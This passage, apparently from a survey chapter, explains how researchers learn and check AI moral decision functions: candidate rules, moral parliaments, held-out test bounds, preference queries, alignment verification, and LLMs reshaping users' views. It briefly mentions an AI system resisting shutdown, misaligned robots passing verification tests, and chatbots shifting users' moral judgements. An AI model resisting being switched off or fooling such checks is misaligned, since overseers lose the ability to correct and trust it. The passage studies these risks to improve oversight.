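A program that keeps both Rule A and Rule B from the previous section abstains on the four pairs, out of 81, where they disagree. If either rule is correct, every verdict the program gives is correct. Suppose the answers are also consistent with a third rule, which compares decades of life gained first and uses dependants only to break ties. This rule disagrees with Rule A whenever one patient would gain more decades and the other has more dependants, which happens in 18 of the 81 pairs. If the program keeps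 this rule too, it answers only 78% of the questions.

If a system gives a verdict only when all the candidate decision functions agree, it will abstain on the conflicts a hospital would most want help with, and someone will still have to decide who gets the kidney. Agreement guarantees a correct verdict only if one of the candidates is correct. If they all ignore a promise to one of the patients, they may agree on the wrong verdict. When people contradict themselves, no candidate fits all their answers, so researchers have to decide how many errors a candidate may make before they discard it.

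A program choosing among many options can give each one the lowest rating it receives from any candidate. For example, if a second candidate correctly rates the railway crash at 0, the crash loses its perfect score and the program sends both trains straight on. This makes the program cautious, since a single candidate can exclude a good option by underrating it. Neth accepts that using several proxies can help but points out that they may all miss the same feature.

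### Giving the function a narrow role

People can also limit the options that the function chooses from. In the kidney exchange study, for example, the learned weights only broke ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants. If people have checked that every option on a list is acceptable, even a badly wrong function will choose an acceptable one. But the function can't choose a better plan that was left off the list, and checking a long list takes a lot of work.

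Another approach is to let the system optimise the function for a while and then correct the function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value keeps rising if people regularly update the function to include the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. This stops working once extra resources would do about as much good for any attribute, and it requires a system that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth replies that people often leave attributes out because they can't measure them, so they may be unable to make the right updates. Neth suggests the more modest approach of stopping the system when things get worse. People would then only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, but harm may appear late or have other causes, and a capable AI system might resist being switched off.

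Keeping a trained system close to some reference behaviour is a standard precaution in training language models. Fluri and colleagues show that even with this precaution, problems similar to those of full optimisation persist.

### Keeping several moral views in play

Some of the mismatch may come from uncertainty about which moral view is correct. One response is to give each view a credence, a probability of being right, instead of building the function on a single view. Suppose a hospital with one kidney to allocate has 60% credence that it should maximise years of life and 40% that it should respect the queue. Patient A would gain more years, and Patient B has waited longer. The hospital could give the kidney to A, give it to B, or give it to A and guarantee B the next one. The scores below are invented.

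| View | Credence | Give it to A | Give it to B | A now, B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise years | 60% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Respect the queue | 40% | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Following the most probable view gives the kidney to A with no guarantee for B. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying each score by the credence in that view and adding the results. Giving the kidney to A scores 6, giving it to B scores 4, and the compromise scores highest, at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2.

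This calculation assumes that a point means the same under both views, which raises the same problem of scale as adding up different people's scores. If the queue view's scores were ten times as large, B would win with 40 points to the compromise's 28.8.

A moral parliament, in which delegates for each view negotiate and then vote, can avoid comparing scores between views. One possible voting system, proportional chances voting, gives each option a probability of winning equal to its share of the votes. If the delegates in the example don't negotiate, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance, so the years delegates can expect a score of 6 and the queue delegates a score of 4. The compromise gives them 8 and 6, so both sides do better by agreeing to it. Multiplying the queue view's scores by ten doesn't change this, because each side compares only its own scores. Negotiations may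 be less clear-cut with more views and options, and the result can depend on which compromises someone thinks to propose.

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a version with language models as delegates. Each delegate writes an answer that fits its moral theory, and the other delegates revise it in turn. In an example about sharing food on a desert island, the utilitarian delegate proposes larger portions for the people who contribute most. After the other two delegates revise it, the proposal gives people the portions they need to be productive and adds a moral obligation to donate any extra food.

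The delegates then score every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. This last step assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same to every delegate, which reintroduces the problem of comparing scores. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. The parliament's loss was 57.3% lower than that of a model asked for a single score, but only the parliament's prompts included examples, which may explain some of the difference.

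They argue that a parliament is harder to game because an answer has to satisfy several theories. That is plausible when the delegates make different mistakes. If they all run on the same language model, a long search could still find an answer they all overrate.

Someone also has to set the credences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how context changes the credence people give each theory, and how this affects the combined verdict. If people give more credence to using a queue for kidneys than for vaccines, credences surveyed in one setting could give the wrong verdict in the other.

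## Checking a discovered function

GenEth's principle matched the answers of the project's own ethicist on all 28 test questions, but it contradicts itself when staying in lane conflicts with keeping a person safe. None of the questions involved that conflict. Every check on a decision function has gaps like this, so researchers need several checks with different gaps. They usually start by measuring agreement on held-out cases.

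### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a function disagrees with its target on a share p of all cases, and researchers test it on n held-out cases that they pick at random. The chance that the test finds no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the smaller this chance becomes. After a perfect score, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would make such a score less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

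p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. The limit is therefore roughly 3/n.

About 11 of GenEth's questions were new to the program. After a perfect score on 11 random questions, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 24% by the exact formula. The shortcut, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 27%. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error in those 3,000 raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

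These limits assume that researchers test only one function. If they test fifty and report one with a perfect score, they have had fifty chances to get that score by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they have to allow each function a risk of only 0.1%, which raises the limit from about 3/n to about 7/n.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Testing a function on three thousand questions about adult patients doesn't show how well it handles children. Testing it on random plans doesn't show what happens when a program optimises the function and seeks out the plans the function overrates. For that use, people should also run the program and examine the plans it ranks highest. In the railway example, this check would reveal the crash, because the program would rank it first.

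### The ceiling on accuracy

Perfect scores are rare when the held-out answers come from people, because people do not always agree with themselves. Suppose a volunteer gives their usual answer with probability s, and a function matches the usual answer in a share a of cases. The function's expected accuracy is then

accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The second term covers the cases where the function predicts the unusual answer and the volunteer happens to give it. When s is 86%, as on one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, even a function that always predicts the usual answer scores only 86%. A function that scores 80% differs from the usual answer only about one time in twelve, though it seems to be wrong one time in five.

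The ceiling depends on the mix of questions. If half are close calls with a stability of 87% and half are easy ones at 99%, the ceiling is 93%. Cousins and colleagues' best models, at about 90%, may be near the ceiling for their data, though nobody has repeated enough of those questions to know. A score above the ceiling suggests that test answers have leaked into the search or that the ceiling estimate is wrong.

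Disagreement between people further limits how accurately a single function can predict all of their judgments. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), hundreds of raters compared pairs of written moral analyses and chose the better one. In the second of two experiments, 73% of raters on average sided with the majority, so a function that always predicted the majority's choice would match only 73% of the individual ratings. This figure overstates the real agreement, because with about nine raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of 64%.

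A function that reaches the ceiling predicts people's answers as well as any function could. It may still reproduce a mistake that people make every time, because such a mistake does not lower the ceiling.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers never see a real volunteer's rule, but they can test the search on a rule they choose. In this known-target test, a program answers the survey using the chosen rule, and the researchers run the search on those answers to see whether it recovers the rule. Because they know the rule, they can compare it with the result on every possible case instead of a sample. Cousins and colleagues used simulated decision-makers for this purpose.

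Planting several rules shows more than planting one. Researchers could plant Rule A from the small kidney survey, then Rule B, and collect 60 simulated answers from each. If the search returns the same function both times, its result for a real volunteer gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. They could also plant a rule that the candidate set cannot express. The search will still return a function, and its score on held-out answers shows how well a wrong function can score. The simulated volunteers should make mistakes about as often as real ones do, or the test will be too easy.

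Researchers could also test the search by programming the simulated volunteer to follow Rule A but mistakenly pass over obese patients. A search based only on the volunteer's choices will include this mistake in the function as if it were one of the volunteer's values.

A method that recovers a planted rule may still fail with people. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) built short tests of whether an agent's preferences about driving match a person's. When a program with a hidden reward function stood in for the person, the best tests classified other reward functions with 100% accuracy. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the accuracy was 72%. Real people may care about things that the listed features leave out, whereas the researchers had built the program's reward function from those features.

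### Asking where the candidates disagree

Random questions are inefficient for choosing between similar candidates. Rules A and B give different answers to only four of the 81 pairs, so it takes about 20 random questions on average to reach one of them. A program that has both rules can run them on every pair, find the four where they differ and ask about one of those first. If each question splits the remaining candidates in half, ten questions are enough to reduce a thousand candidates to one.

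People sometimes answer inconsistently, so a single answer should not eliminate a candidate rule. If a volunteer gives their usual answer 86% of the time, one answer favours the rule that predicts it over a rule that predicts the opposite by about 6 to 1, and two matching answers favour it by about 38 to 1.

Active preference learning automates the choice of question. A common method picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the candidates the most:

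expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be right. If one gives Patient A a 90% chance and the other gives 10%, the average prediction is 50%, and the question is expected to provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which candidate is right. If both give 50%, it provides none. The best questions are those on which the candidates confidently disagree.

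*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this method to robots that learn from a person's demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it seemed to learn about the second and assumes the third hardly matters. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features. In simulations with planted weights, the robot's choices after five questions were on average 13% better than those of the standard method.

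The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 people, this improved the result, especially when combined with the better choice of questions. But in simulations where only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who attend to one feature give no information about how to trade it off against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature. Errors in the initial sorting also carry over into the questions.

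A moral survey would probably suffer more from such instructions. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study measured how well people conveyed a goal they had been given. Someone deciding who gets a kidney may not have settled how much dependants matter, and an instruction to concentrate on dependants could help create the answer. Questions that separate the candidates also tend to be hard choices, on which people waver most. These questions can only distinguish between candidates the search has kept, so they never test a feature that every candidate ignores.

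Because researchers pick these questions deliberately, the answers do not form a random sample. The 3/n rule needs a separate set of random cases.

### Properties that need no human answers

Some errors in a function can be found without knowing people's moral judgments. If the function prefers Patient A when A is on the left, it should still prefer A on the right. Its preferences should be transitive, and changing a patient's name should not change the verdict. Computers can run such checks on far more cases than people could judge. The 81 possible patients in Boerstler and colleagues' first study form 85,320 groups of three, and a program can check each group for cycles. A function that decided every pair by tossing a coin would have a cycle in about a quarter of the groups.

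Language models often fail checks of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the models' answers. It concludes that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences do not hold up. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two questions describe logically the same situation. Researchers can detect this by asking both whether the hospital should give A the kidney and whether it should refuse A the kidney, since answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

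A more demanding check is whether verdicts change in the right direction when a case changes. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more choiceworthy than the one below it. A ladder might run from saving one patient to saving seven. When asked directly, the models ordered the statements correctly about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared every rung with the same outside alternatives, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options in half the trials. A higher rung should win more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and a model that had not been trained to be an assistant scored 10%. Some failures may be due to chance, because a win rate from 20 trials can easily be off by ten percentage points.

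Passing these checks is weak evidence that a function reflects the right values. Any function that scores each patient separately avoids cycles automatically, even if it gives the kidney to whoever would benefit least. A function that returns a tie for every pair passes the checks for order, cycles and irrelevant changes. Researchers also need to vary a detail that should matter and see whether the verdict changes.

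Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this with 22 language models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started from dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family members. Most of the resulting shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

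People's verdicts also shifted, but by different amounts. In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect, at 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at 8. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. Agreement on the original dilemmas also did not predict agreement on the shifts. One model matched people on only 35% of the original dilemmas but followed their shifts comparatively well for two of the three variations. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, too few to rank the models reliably. Still, a held-out test of only the original dilemmas could not detect a mismatch in how context changes the verdict.

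Someone has to decide which changes ought to matter, and calling a feature irrelevant is a normative assumption. Many people would break the law to get medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. A personal assistant might reasonably show the same partiality, while a program that allocates a hospital's kidneys should probably ignore whether a patient is related to the surgeon.

### Certifying a function with a short test

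Under strong assumptions, a few questions can replace thousands. Take the small kidney survey again, with Rule B (decades gained plus 1.5 times dependants) as the target. Suppose the function under test also adds up weighted features, with an unknown weight u for each decade and v for each dependant. Two questions are enough to check it:

1. Should the kidney go to a patient who gains one decade or to one who has one dependant? Rule B picks the dependant, so a function that agrees has v > u.
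2. Should it go to a patient who gains two decades or to one who has one dependant? Rule B picks the decades, so a function that agrees has 2u > v.

In each question, the patients score zero on the other feature. The answers imply that both weights are positive and that v is between one and two times u. Every function with such weights agrees with Rule B on all 81 pairs. Correct answers to two random questions could still leave a disagreement rate of up to 78%.

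Without the assumption about the function's form, correct answers to these two questions would not show that the function is right. A table that stored those two answers and chose the left-hand patient in every other case would also pass.

Brown and colleagues extend this idea to agents that act over many steps. They call a robot aligned with a person if everything the robot might do is optimal by the person's reward function. For each situation, the test compares a best action with a worse one and requires that

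w′ · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0

Here w′ stands for the robot's weights, and Φ for the expected total of each feature after an action, with later steps counting for less. A program removes the inequalities that follow from others, which can leave very few. In a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions were enough. In the driving experiment, one of the tests with perfect accuracy used six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered.

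A tester can get an exact guarantee that a robot is aligned with them only if they know their own reward function, the robot acts rationally on its own reward function, and both functions are weighted sums of the same features. The tester also needs access to the robot's weights, preferences, rewards or estimates of future value. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact certification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three approximate tests for this case. The best was nearly always right in simple grid worlds, but all three could pass a misaligned robot.

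The certificate normally covers one environment. If a survey allowed patients who gain three decades, a function could pass both questions above and still disagree with Rule B. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can cover an infinite family of environments with the same states and rewards. The proof assumes that the tester can design the test environments and see everything the robot would do in them, which few real testers can do.

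Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that features can be complicated, that a neural network can learn them, and that some robots can detect when a person's input doesn't fit the robot's features. This makes the method more widely applicable, but a person can also overlook a feature. If the tester's reward function leaves out promises, the test will certify a robot that breaks them. The test also assumes that the robot's answers reflect the values it acts on.

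### Whether the reasons support the verdict

A function can give the right verdict for a bad reason, then fail in cases where that reason leads to the wrong verdict. Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale.

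Imitation is one obstacle to testing competence. Language models are trained on the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a convincing explanation may only repeat what others have written. Haas and colleagues recommend new questions that are unlike anything in the training data and that a model will get wrong if it guesses the expected answer. One of their examples involves an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination. Models can also give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form, so the researchers want tests that vary the format as well as the facts, both relevant (a lie protects a surprise party) and irrelevant (a lie is told on a Monday). They add that moral standards differ between cultures, a problem that better test design cannot resolve.

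Existing evaluations rarely go this far. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, 28 tested consistency and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

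Researchers could check whether a model's stated reason is the real one by changing the facts it cites. Suppose a model chooses Patient B and its explanation cites B's two children as the deciding factor. If researchers remove the children from the description and the model still chooses B just as firmly, now citing B's waiting time, the first explanation was probably wrong. The test needs many cases, because in any single case the first explanation could still be accurate if either advantage alone was enough to favor B.

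Snoswell and colleagues also object to scoring verdicts against a single correct answer. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so a system should stay within a reasonable range, give good reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. This objection is weak if the function is meant to match people's present judgements. It is much stronger if the function is meant to capture what is right, although someone must still decide which verdicts are reasonable.

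### Cases that do not point out what matters

Most test cases are short descriptions in which nearly every detail is morally relevant, and a kidney survey even lists the relevant features. Whoever writes the case has already decided much of what is morally relevant, as the ethicist does for GenEth.

Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps. In their first experiment, six language models and members of the public analysed 12 published dilemmas, and 590 raters compared the analyses. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills tested, which included identifying relevant features and weighing them. The second experiment used 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and three models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the public's answer on this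 skill, calculated from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, fell from 53% to 41%. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

The irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop. The first set of cases came from published datasets that the models might have seen in training, while the second was new. The raters also came mostly from North America in the first experiment and from Britain in the second.

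A later study has largely superseded the result. Lazar, who worked on both, reports that the newer one used 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, surrounding chat transcripts or other distractions. The models picked out much the same features with and without the distractions, although a very small model became badly confused. Lazar acknowledges that the test may not be sensitive enough. The test also measures only whether a model's list of features stays the same, so a model that overlooked a promise in both versions would appear stable.

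### Whether low scores reflect the model or the test

For the benchmark *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026), philosophers wrote detailed scoring criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. According to Lazar, the best models satisfied only about 60% to 70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that much of the shortfall comes from the test. A good analysis of a dilemma doesn't have to mention everything a philosopher might list. The philosophers also had a different task from the models, so the scores lacked a human baseline.

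Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the points in the human lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those lists, the models' original answers scored 18.4 percentage points higher on average.

The second result is good evidence that the original scores were too low. The first shows less than it seems to. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the human points and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84%, although LLaMA's written analyses scored 18 points lower. A test on which a small, old model beats a much stronger one probably doesn't measure much of what makes moral reasoning good. A long list can cover many considerations without showing how to weigh them, and Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing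 the considerations from organising them into a sound answer.

Any score below 100% leaves open whether the function or the test is at fault. Before blaming the function, researchers should have competent people take the same test under the same instructions. If the function scores 70% and these people do too, the problem may be in the criteria or the questions.

### When the system changes its users

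In all these checks, researchers compare the function with people's judgements and treat those judgements as fixed. Once people use a system based on the function, its verdicts may change their judgements, so agreement could rise even though the function has not improved.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with 124 people. The researchers programmed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from overall welfare. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards welfare.

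Before the discussions, the two groups were almost identical. Afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned towards rules 0.90 standard deviations more than the other group, and those who had talked to the welfare-based version leaned towards welfare 0.98 standard deviations more. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment such shifts also affected people's views on social policies.

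Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. Memory is another possible explanation, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and had discussed every one. The experiment also involved far more moral argument than most people have with a chatbot. It still shows that a system can move its users' judgements towards its own in a single session.

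Suppose a hospital's function agrees with 80% of its doctors' judgements at launch and 90% a year later, although nobody has changed the function. Using the system may have moved the doctors' judgements closer to the function's outputs. Asking the doctors whether they approve of the function cannot show whether this happened. The hospital needs judgements from before the launch and, ideally, from similar doctors who never used the system. If the function still agrees with 80% of the non-users' judgements, the system has probably influenced its users.

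Influence is not always harmful, since the doctors may have heard good arguments and improved their views. But in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards whichever principles the researchers had assigned to them, so the movement is poor evidence that those principles were right.

### Matching failures to checks

| Failure | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The function fits the training cases but not new ones | Agreement on random held-out cases |
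| The candidate set is too simple for people's judgements | A held-out score well below the ceiling |
| The search cannot recover a rule, even one in its candidate set | A known-target test |
| Several surviving candidates fit the answers equally well | Questions on which those candidates disagree |
| The function overrates a rare, terrible option | Human review of the options it ranks highest |
| Verdicts form cycles or depend on order and wording | Property checks |
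| The function ignores a change that should matter | Paired cases that differ only in that respect |
| An agent has the right features but the wrong weights | Alignment verification |
| The stated reasons did not produce the verdict | Removing the cited facts and asking again |
| The system overlooks what nobody points out | New cases with the relevant facts buried in detail |
| A low score comes from a flawed test | Having competent people take the same test |
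| The system has changed its users' views | Judgements from before the launch and from non-users |
| The function copies a mistake that most people share | None of these alone, because someone must first argue that it is a mistake |
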